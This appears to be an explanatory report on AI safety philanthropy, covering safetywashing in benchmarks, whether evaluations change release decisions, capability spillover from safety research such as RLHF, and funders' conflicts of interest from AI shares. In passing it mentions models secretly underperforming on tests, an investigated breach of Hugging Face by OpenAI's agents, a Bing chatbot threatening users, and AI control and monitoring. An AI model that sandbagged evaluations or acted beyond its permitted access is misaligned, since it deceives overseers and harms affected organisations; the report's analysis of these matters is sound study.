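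| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with users' preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Alignment with users' preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Supervising AI on questions too hard for most people | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Bias in ambiguous situations | BBQ Ambiguous | –37.3% |
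| Discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Ethical behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | –49.9% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | –66.8% |

A developer can raise its score on benchmarks that correlate highly with general capabilities by training a larger model. Advertising the higher score as progress on safety is "safetywashing", the term in the paper's title. A grant for such a benchmark therefore adds little as safety work.

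The negative figures are more useful to a safety funder. More capable models tended to flatter users more and behave less ethically in the games, so a method that reverses these trends does something that ordinary development would not. Ren and colleagues suspect that tests of ethical knowledge track capability more than tests of conduct do, but they warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring them.

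A benchmark that correlates strongly with capabilities across models can still be useful for comparing safety methods on one model. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, also rewards accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5% across language models. But if a researcher tries two ways of adjusting confidence on the same model, accuracy stays roughly constant, so the Brier score can show which works better.

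The small number of models also makes the 40% threshold less reliable. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% could reflect a true value anywhere from about 2% to 68%, and several of these models come from the same families, so they aren't fully independent. But the strongest results, such as those for ETHICS and TruthfulQA, are far too large for chance to explain.

There appears to be no full replication on models from 2025 and 2026. One would be valuable because developers have since changed how they train models, which could have weakened some of these relationships. For example, a company that trains specifically against flattery might produce a model that is both more capable and less flattering. Repeating the analysis would be cheap by the standards of AI grants, and a funder could require it for every new safety benchmark it funds.

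The method should not be used to reject tests of dangerous capabilities. Cybench is meant to show when models get better at hacking, so a close relationship with general capability is not a defect. But it would be a mistake to count a higher score as a safety gain.

### Whether results change decisions

The clearest cases of a test changing a developer's decision involve biological and chemical weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and extra safeguards because, after testing, it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help people with only basic training make such weapons. OpenAI also added safeguards when it released GPT-5, which, according to Coefficient Giving, had reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse.

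In both cases the developer released the model but changed how it did so. It relied on many tests, including private ones, so it is hard to say how much any grant-funded benchmark contributed. The government institutes that used Cybench and LAB-Bench in 2024 had no power to stop a release.

General capability tests can also affect these decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 offers reassurance partly on the grounds that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low risk from misalignment. That argument depends on measuring ordinary abilities accurately, which is the best case for benchmarks such as TheAgentCompany. A model that secretly underperforms, or a test that is too easy, would undermine the conclusion.

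METR examined this kind of reasoning in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that the same methods would detect a rise in risk.

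The review shows that outside evaluators can learn things no public benchmark could have revealed. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A grant can pay for the staff who do such a review, but only the developer can give them access to the material. In its 2025 call, Coefficient named limited access as one of the three main obstacles to good evaluation and offered to fund technical ways around it.

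METR published the review about three months after the date that Anthropic's claim covered. Customers were already using the models by then, which limits what the review could change, but it can still influence how Anthropic assesses its next models. If METR is right that the models' limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as capabilities grow, and Anthropic will need better evidence about its safeguards.

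Evaluators may also have to work out what happened after a failure. METR and Redwood Research, one of Coefficient's largest grantees, investigated a breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026. This kind of inquiry examines what agents did on a real company's systems, so it avoids the doubt about whether a benchmark resembles the real world. It can also show which earlier tests missed the problem. But it comes too late to prevent the first incident, and it requires experienced investigators at short notice, so a funder has to support them before anyone knows what they will be needed for.

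## Does philanthropic safety research also advance capabilities?

Safety research can advance capabilities a good deal, but philanthropy has funded little of the work known to have done so. The clearest case is training from human feedback, which helped turn language models into ChatGPT and came mostly from staff at OpenAI and DeepMind. Methods that developers can build straight into products are the most likely to advance capabilities, while theory, which companies have shown little interest in funding, is probably the least likely.

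Safety grants can advance capabilities through techniques, insights and people. A technique can make products more useful, which brings in revenue for building the next model. An insight into how models learn may help developers train them with less computing power. A researcher who enters the field on a grant may later take a job making models more capable.

### How training from human feedback works

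After its main training, a language model can only continue a text. If a user asks it a question, it may reply with more questions, because web pages often list several in a row. Training from human feedback, also called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), turns such a model into an assistant:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
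2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people prefer.
4. The language model writes more answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, since it might otherwise find strange text that the reward model overrates.

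In the third step, developers usually assume that

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, a person has about a 73% chance of preferring A.

The method rewards answers that people approve of, which may not be true or safe. This problem becomes more serious as models take on work that people cannot easily check.

### From safety research to ChatGPT

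Paul Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI after joining in 2017. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he explains that he saw human judgement of a model's actions as the simplest plausible basis for alignment. He expected the basic version to fail eventually, but thought researchers needed to build it before they could study its failures. He also wanted to prepare for more ambitious methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

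The first published experiments, in 2017, used video games and simulated robots. A trial with language models that summer did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team at OpenAI, which completed its first language project in 2019. Other colleagues later brought the method into products. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

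OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Training on human feedback contributed to its success, but so did a stronger underlying model and a free, simple chat page.

Philanthropy played a small part in this. In 2017 OpenAI was still a nonprofit funded by donations, and Open Philanthropy had promised it $30 million over three years, but as general support rather than for this research. DeepMind, which Google owned, worked with OpenAI on the first experiments. By the time OpenAI put the method into products, it was relying on investors, mainly Microsoft. The case shows that safety research can produce a large spillover, but it provides little evidence about how often philanthropic grants lead to one.

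### How much it sped up AI

Christiano's "wild" guess is that his work on human feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

He argued that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered commercially, and that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also doubted that a lost week mattered much, because delaying the surge of interest after ChatGPT by a week would also have delayed the safety work that followed. On this view, the lost week was like a week in 2018, when few people were working to reduce the risk.

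Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. He credited human feedback with most of ChatGPT's success, and thought ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also pointed out that the only other capabilities-focused developer to set up its own version of the method was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built something equally good. Habryka did not count this as independent evidence, because Schulman also cared about safety.

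Habryka's and Christiano's estimates moved closer once they agreed on what they were measuring. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano found plausible. They still disagreed about how much time was lost as a result.

| Estimate | Cause | Powerful AI arrives sooner by | Safety work lost, at $2 billion a year |
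|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | A few days | About $20M |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | $40M–$150M |
| Habryka | ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | $310M–$610M |

The last column uses the illustrative safety budget from the grant example. The column overstates the loss if Christiano is right that the lost time came from a period with little safety work.

Habryka's figure is higher partly because he expected much of the extra money to go directly towards building human-level AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback, which implies at least four weeks for the method itself.

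Both men were guessing, and neither was a neutral judge. Christiano had helped create the method, and Habryka had spent about two years arguing that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that threatened some users, and Habryka took this as a sign of what happens without human feedback. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and another commenter blamed poor training data.

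Neither estimate clearly accounts for later reasoning models. From 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, often scoring answers automatically instead of relying on human preferences. The earlier work gave OpenAI experience in applying reinforcement learning to language models, so it may have advanced capabilities more than either man assumed in 2023.

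The safety benefits came later than Christiano had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but they needed models about 100 times larger. He conceded that researchers could have waited for others to develop human feedback and worked on methods suited to smaller models in the meantime. A funder considering similar work should therefore ask how soon the safety benefit will follow the commercial one.

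### Spillover by research area

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by kind of research. It also discusses whether each kind improves a company's reputation, helps it comply with regulation or makes its products more useful. The spillover ratings below are rough inferences from its discussion of product usefulness.

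| Research area | Share of papers | Likely spillover | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and oversight | 39% | High | Makes models more helpful |
| Interpretability | 24% | Uncertain | May show how to design better models |
| Robustness | 13% | Moderate | Opens up high-stakes uses, but can lower peak performance |
| Theory and formal proofs of safety | 3% | Low | Does little for current models |
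| Small models made to misbehave for study | 1% | Low | Teaches little about building better products |

Companies have the strongest reasons to fund the safety research that most advances capabilities, because that research makes their products more useful. A grant to improve ordinary training from human feedback would therefore probably add little to what would happen anyway or replace money a developer would have spent itself, so it would mainly waste money rather than speed up AI.

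Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour oversight methods that already work and to neglect speculative ones such as debate. But speculative methods could also advance capabilities substantially if they succeed. If an AI system can reliably judge work that people cannot, developers can use its judgements to train models on that work. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in 2026 that trial and error with such methods could produce models well beyond human ability, even if the chosen methods fail to keep them aligned.

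Interpretability research has produced at least one insight that helped to build models. In 2023 researchers designed Hyena, a new type of language model, partly by testing designs on small tasks that interpretability research had linked to how models learn from their prompts. They reported that Hyena matched the standard design with 20% less computing power on medium-length text. A descendant of Hyena underlies the biological model Evo 2, which shows that a spillover can turn up in a different field from the original work. Much of the interpretability research came from Anthropic, so this too is weak evidence about grants.

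Robustness research makes models behave acceptably on unusual or hostile inputs. A hospital or carmaker can then use them where an occasional failure would be intolerable, so Delaney and colleagues consider this research key to selling AI more widely. It increases adoption more than it improves what the best models can do. Removing dangerous knowledge, by unlearning or by filtering training data, has a similar but weaker effect.

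Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. Proving that an AI system will stay within safe limits is extremely hard with today's models, and success might at first mean simpler and weaker systems. Proving that AI-written code is correct is much closer to a product. Open Philanthropy supported Theorem, a research nonprofit working on this, which has since become a startup backed by Y Combinator, according to Coefficient Giving. Tools that verify AI-written code make it safer but also easier to sell. Developers could also use proof checkers for reinforcement learning, because the checkers can mark a model's attempts automatically.

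Delaney and colleagues expect companies to do little work on theory and formal proofs of safety, interactions between several AI systems, and small models built to misbehave. They suggest that progress in these areas may depend on governments, academics and philanthropists. The British public agency ARIA already funds part of this work and has put £59 million into AI with formal safety guarantees.

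The shares count papers rather than money, and companies keep some safety research secret. The field has also changed since July 2024. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control (ways to contain AI systems that may be misaligned), but Irving now describes control as part of the leading developers' plans. A funder would need a new count before treating an area as neglected.

### Where trainees go

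MATS, a fellowship that Coefficient supports, pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks. Its summer 2026 programme offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing and travel. By then 446 people had taken part, and MATS said about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security.

The figure includes people at AI companies. In an earlier announcement, MATS counted more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood and METR. It did not break that total down by employer, so the share at frontier developers is unclear.

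The best public detail comes from *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), which surveyed the first four cohorts. Of roughly 157 alumni, 72 (46%) replied, and 78% of those, about 56 people, worked on alignment or control or did alignment research independently. The share across all four cohorts would be 36% if none of the nonrespondents did such work and 90% if all of them did. It is probably below 78%, because people who have left the field may be less likely to answer.

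MATS reports that three of its alumni described their work as AI capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the main stage of training, and another combined pretraining with alignment at the same company. The third worked with startups meant to improve safety. Some alumni therefore go into capability work, but there is no sign that many do.

A training programme might still improve the balance even if more of its trainees went into capabilities work. Suppose that out of 100 trainees, 80 go into safety and 10 into capabilities, and that none would have done so without the programme. The break-even factor would then be eight times that of an evenly split grant. For the programme to worsen the balance, the 10 capabilities researchers would have to be, on average, more than 800 times as productive as the average researcher on the illustrative figures, or 32 times on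 the harshest assumptions. One exceptional engineer might be 32 times as productive, but a group of ten is unlikely to average that.

The calculation depends on jobs being correctly labelled "safety". A graduate who improves human feedback at OpenAI counts towards the 80%, although the main effect of the job may be a better product. Christiano thought the strongest argument against safety researchers' early work at OpenAI was that they helped train language models at all, regardless of their work on human feedback. Staff can also change roles later, as the founders of Mechanize did.

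The 80% figure shows that most MATS alumni go on to do what they regard as safety work, but not how many would have done so anyway. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes a 2025 survey, with 123 replies, that asked alumni what they attributed to the programme, and warns that successful graduates were more likely to answer. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. This should now be easier, because MATS began reviewing applications centrally in 2026. A funder could ask MATS to follow both groups for several years and record their employers and teams.

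### Coefficient's grant to Resolution

Resolution, originally called Sequent, aims to find stronger reasons to expect that a superintelligent AI would be safe than tests on today's models can provide. Its leader, Irving, was previously chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and his co-founders come from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. They plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

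According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and the organisation's computing needs. Part of the money will go to outside researchers. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) had set a stricter standard for new "moonshots" in aligning superintelligence, so it seems to have quickly become more willing to fund ambitious projects.

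Resolution will pursue several lines of research at once because it does not consider any of them likely to succeed alone. One is the theory of how models learn. Another is oversight, where it hopes to prove that a method such as debate would produce safe behaviour under stated assumptions. Such a proof would not apply directly to real neural networks, so Resolution will also run small and medium-sized experiments. It plans no large training runs, which removes one obvious way its work could advance capabilities.

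The main argument for low spillover is that theory is far from current products. Delaney and colleagues think alternatives to today's training methods are unlikely to make AI more useful while larger models keep improving. Irving says frontier developers do hardly any alignment theory because experiments have worked so well for them. If theory were a cheap way to improve products, these companies would have good reason to fund it themselves.

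Some theoretical results are warnings with little commercial use. Irving describes experiments at OpenAI in which pairs of people debated answers to physics problems before a judge who did not know the solutions. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. Resolution intends to publish obstacles like this as readily as successes, because such obstacles may show that developers need to slow down.

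However, successful theory may become useful for products. Resolution expects that a better understanding of learning will improve the later stages of training in the near term, and it wants to identify the periods of training that most affect a model's behaviour. A developer could use the same knowledge to train capable models more cheaply. Theory also takes time to produce results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once a leading supporter of abstract work on AI agents, has moved away from that work because it doubts that results will come soon enough.

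The greatest spillover from this grant may come from Resolution's plan to automate research. AI systems would propose and prove theorems, write code and run experiments, while people choose the questions. A proof is easier to check than most research, which is why Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate. Resolution also plans to record how experts judge which ideas are promising, so that models can learn to do the same. That skill would be just as useful for improving AI systems, which is why frontier developers want it. They can collect similar data from their own staff, so Resolution's data might add little, but it would still be worth protecting. Resolution says it will publish by default after checking for dangerous uses, and a funder could ask whether the check covers research tools and data as well as papers.

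Irving gives another reason why automation may help capabilities more than alignment. Developers usually notice and fix mistakes in capability research because they produce a weak model, whereas a mistake in aligning a superintelligent system might go unnoticed until it was too late to correct. Resolution itself is not confident that automated alignment research will work in time.

Buying AI services from frontier developers also gives them revenue. If Resolution spent half of its grant this way, and the companies put all $80 million into capabilities, that would buy about three and a half hours of progress at the illustrative rate. A shortage of researchers could reduce the grant's benefit more than this spending would. Resolution acknowledges that it may hire experienced people whom other new safety groups need, in which case part of the $160 million would shift safety work between groups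 without adding to it.

### Faster adoption as a cost or a benefit

Critics of useful safety research worry that it fixes faults that hold back sales of AI products. Higher sales attract investment and new competitors, and Habryka feared that large companies racing one another would be less careful and harder to regulate.

Christiano thinks it unwise to slow AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax system so that taxes stay painful and unpopular. He also argues that faults can hide how capable a model is. Investment would then stay low for a while and surge once people noticed the model's capabilities, leaving less time to respond. He expects most effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones, so reaching that stage gradually could help.

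His argument is weaker if useful products mainly pay for the next model. Irving believes the world could gain enormously from existing models for years even if companies stopped training new ones. If so, people do not need faster capability research to benefit from safer AI. A limit on new training would let useful safety methods spread without shortening the time left to prepare, but a grant for a safety technique cannot impose that limit.

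Usefulness also affects whether developers adopt a safety method. Irving suggests that methods which work for alignment may be two to ten times slower than those that do not, and that companies in a race would struggle to accept the delay. A grant that made a safe method much faster could speed up model development, but it might also persuade developers to use the method.

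## What happens when funds back AI companies or draw their money from them?

Backing an AI company has given safety-minded funders some access to its decisions but little lasting control. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 came with a board seat, but no public record links a particular decision to that seat. Early investors in Anthropic helped build a developer that pays unusual attention to safety and is also a strong competitor. Shares in the two companies are becoming a major source of money for philanthropy, so some donors who pay for scrutiny of AI companies will lose money if that scrutiny lowers a company's value.

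### The OpenAI board seat

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) promised OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023 that the seat was meant to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage, and that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions.

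*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) put the $30 million grant at 3% of OpenAI's eventual endowment, since its founding donors had pledged $1 billion. But OpenAI received only about $130 million in donations as a nonprofit, and the grant equals 23% of that. The nonprofit had expenses of $51 million in 2018, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026), so one year's instalment of the grant would have covered about a fifth of that year's expenses.

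Hoffman objected to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI whatever its size. If it was large, it was helping to expand an organisation that he believed increased the danger from AI. If it was small, OpenAI must have wanted something other than money, most obviously the endorsement of a leading safety funder. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so outsiders could easily have read it as a strong recommendation.

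The $30 million grant probably sped up OpenAI only slightly. Without it, OpenAI could have asked its founding donors for more of what they had pledged, or turned to investors before 2019. The grant would cover seven months of OpenAI's work at its 2018 rate of spending. If OpenAI would have raised 90% of the money elsewhere, the grant added about three weeks of work. The effect may have been larger, because frontier research is unpredictable and extra money pays for more attempts.

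Habryka estimates that ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. At the illustrative rate of $2 billion of safety work a year, the lost safety work would be worth more than $30 million only if the grant deserved at least 5% to 10% of the credit for ChatGPT. That seems too much credit, because OpenAI had taken $1 billion from Microsoft before it built GPT-3.

The seat's effect is harder to judge. While Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first, created a for-profit arm, and accepted Microsoft's investment. Board discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether he influenced any of these decisions. He left in 2021 over a conflict of interest, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic.

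Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not sustain the decision against opposition from employees and investors.

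Karnofsky defended the grant ten months before that crisis and did not consider it one of Open Philanthropy's worse ones. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and cared more about the risks than its probable replacement would have. He was judging his own decision, and has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*. Critics think the grant made OpenAI look safer than it was and encouraged safety-minded people to work there.

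### Safety donors in Anthropic

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic, according to Manifund) also invested. At least five of the thirteen AI safety funders in Manifund's table either invested in that round or have a main donor who did. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was also a safety donor, invested another $500 million.

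Supporters of these investments argue that somebody would build frontier AI anyway, so it was better to have a careful developer among the leaders. Safety researchers at such a company can study the most capable models, and the company can show rivals that precautions are practical. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to rising capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Anthropic's example may have influenced them, but governments and outside evaluators were also pressing for such policies.

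Critics reply that Anthropic's investors funded another competitor, which makes disaster more likely in some models of AI races. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race, but OpenAI started one anyway by releasing ChatGPT that November.

It is also uncertain how much difference the first round of funding made. Several of Anthropic's founders had led work on GPT-3, so ordinary investors might well have backed them anyway. Safety-minded investors may have given them more freedom to spend on research with no immediate commercial use. Amazon and Google later invested billions of dollars, so the early investors probably have little control over the company now.

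An investor can still oppose the commercial interests of a company they fund. In March 2023, Tallinn signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The pause would have applied to Anthropic.

A successful investment, unlike a grant, can also pay for later safety work. Bass (2026), a critic who wants Congress to investigate Anthropic's finances, claims that Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money. By his account, the shares' value rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. If he is right, the shares are worth more than seven years of Coefficient's AI safety grants, which total roughly $1 billion a year.

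### The $40 billion projection

Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Beaty reports that the stake was worth $130 billion in October 2025, when an agreement with regulators left the foundation's board in charge of the company. The foundation pledged $25 billion, or 19% of the stake's value, for curing diseases and AI resilience, and set no deadline.

Anthropic's shareholders could give even more. The company listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The 5% of shares that Anthropic has pledged to its own public benefit fund would be worth $75 billion at that valuation.

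Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, describe the fund as a limited-liability company. American law requires a private foundation to distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, which would be $3.75 billion on $75 billion. The fund will have no such minimum and will have to disclose less. Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political donations but has said little about what the fund will support. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told them the pledge was more a plan to act later than a step taken now.

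The best-known estimate of all this giving comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. In May 2026 she put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Giving away 10% of that a year would amount to $37 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rounded this to about $40 billion in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He compared it to four or five Gates Foundations, but noted that this is less than a tenth of all American giving.

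The result depends heavily on share prices and on how fast donors give. Ransohoff thinks it could approach $100 billion if valuations double and donors give faster, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The other rows below apply different assumptions to her figures.

| Assumption | Assets | Share given each year | Yearly giving |
|---|---|---|---|
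| Ransohoff's main estimate | $370B | 10% | $37B |
| Donors give at the legal minimum for foundations | $370B | 5% | $18.5B |
| Valuations halve | $185B | 10% | $18.5B |
| Valuations halve and donors give at the minimum | $185B | 5% | $9.3B |
| Valuations double and donors give faster | $740B | 13.5% | $100B |

The projection also depends on both companies listing their shares and on shareholders keeping their promises. Anthropic has now listed at a higher valuation than it had in the spring, and OpenAI plans to list in 2027.

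Only part of the money would go to AI safety. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has mentioned disease research and sharing prosperity around the world as likely causes. If a tenth of the $37 billion went to AI safety, that would be twice what Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much would reach Coefficient Giving, because each donor will decide individually. Coefficient still expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new giving and is preparing to grow in 2027 and 2028, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

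### Scrutiny funded by AI shares

TNW argues that budgets for examining AI companies will increasingly follow those companies' share prices. Suppose an evaluation group has a yearly budget of $20 million, 80% of it from donors whose wealth is in AI shares. If the shares fall by 60% and the donors cut their grants in proportion, the budget drops to $10.4 million. The group might have to lay off half its staff, and a later recovery in share prices would not immediately bring them back.

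TNW also expects the need for scrutiny to grow as the money runs out. This is only partly convincing, because a crash would cut spending on capabilities too. If safety and capability spending both halved, the effort ratio would stay the same and dangerous capabilities would probably arrive later. But evaluators would still have to examine the models already in use, and a developer short of cash would have more reason to skimp on precautions.

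Donors can reduce this risk by selling some shares early and paying evaluators several years in advance. Shareholders usually have to wait months after a listing to sell, and those who expect the price to rise may wait longer. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, a critical article on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same concern about philanthropy beyond AI, arguing that Coefficient and GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, now both depend on one volatile source of money.

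Donors also gain when the companies under scrutiny grow. If Good Ventures does hold $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, a critical report that lowered their price by 5% would cost it $385 million, more than the $351 million Coefficient committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. This could matter even if nobody at Good Ventures is greedy. A donor who intends to give everything away could sincerely believe that Anthropic's growth is good for safety because it pays for more grants.

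The OpenAI Foundation has an even more direct conflict of interest, since it also controls OpenAI. Taylor includes independent testing of AI models in its plans, and OpenAI's models are obvious candidates. At the October 2025 valuation, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation $13 billion, 13 times its first-year spending target.

Bass goes further and says that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, is effectively on Anthropic's payroll, because the organisations behind it depend on Anthropic's success. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 does not fit that claim well. But an evaluator that publishes one critical review may still have avoided proposing other investigations because a funder might not like them.

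Bass's stronger point is that the same people move between these organisations. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient, sat on OpenAI's board, and now works at Anthropic, where his wife is president. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation" and says it has less of a personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than others do. Even so, people in a small community may have the same blind spots, which a rule about shares cannot correct.

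### Coefficient's and Astralis's rules

In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it would give away the shares it receives when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies. The shares go straight to a charity that distributes mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). Coefficient wants to invest because companies do some of the most important safety work. According to Manifund, it expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies before the end of 2027.

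Without the rule, Coefficient could profit from its own policy grants. For example, it could own part of a company that sells security tools to AI developers while funding a think tank that wants the law to require such tools. Once the Against Malaria Foundation owns the shares, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures gains directly if the law passes. Coefficient may still benefit indirectly, because it has supported the foundation for 15 years and could give it less if the shares became valuable, but that incentive is much weaker than the one the rule removes.

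The rule has more serious gaps. It applies to future investments, so it does not clearly cover shares that Good Ventures already owns, including any in Anthropic. It is also only a default, so it allows exceptions. And it does not stop Coefficient from accepting donations from Anthropic's founders and staff, who may become some of its largest donors. Coefficient could be wary of offending them even if it owned no shares.

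Coefficient Giving has separate rules for its staff, who may not trade in companies on a restricted list or use confidential information to trade. A trading ban does not by itself require them to sell shares they already own. Coefficient also encourages staff who might join a board to consider acting as observers or giving detailed feedback instead. Observers have fewer conflicting duties than directors but cannot vote, so this approach gives up some of the influence that Open Philanthropy sought at OpenAI.

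The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work mainly in Europe and Asia, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. It pools money from well over a dozen donors in several countries and says no single donor dominates. An evaluator that Astralis funds would therefore have less reason to fear offending any one company or rich family.

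This independence limits how much Astralis can raise. All of the $370 billion in Ransohoff's estimate belongs to the OpenAI Foundation or to Anthropic's founders and employees, so Astralis would have to refuse nearly all of it. It hopes to reach $100 million in 2026, a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit. Manifund does not mention investors in its description of the rule, so someone who owned AI shares but had never worked at an AI company could apparently still give. Most wealthy people own some AI shares through ordinary investment funds, so excluding them all would leave very few donors.

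### Influence over AI policy

Some critics would object to the safety donors' influence even if the donors owned no AI shares. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said the fellows drew attention away from present harms and towards distant catastrophes. They also worried that strict licensing rules would protect leading developers from smaller rivals.

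Bass makes a similar accusation and adds that the same money supports journalism about the dangers of AI. He believes this network creates alarm and then offers itself as the solution. His argument shows that some people could benefit from public fear, but not that the fear is unjustified. Researchers with no connection to these donors have also warned of catastrophic risks.

The critics have a stronger point about whose priorities count. Coefficient has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that most people in that movement do not consider fighting authoritarianism or racism the best use of charitable money. Funders such as Humanity AI care more about these problems. If one group pays for much of the expertise that officials rely on, its ranking of dangers could shape the law before the public has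 debated that ranking.

Berger replies that philanthropy is filling a gap, because governments move slowly, their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and companies should not regulate themselves. He told Smith that an organisation such as Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the breach of Hugging Face, clearly would not exist without donations. He also hopes that regulators will later hire people who gain expertise at such groups. That prospect worries critics who see these jobs as a route to influence.

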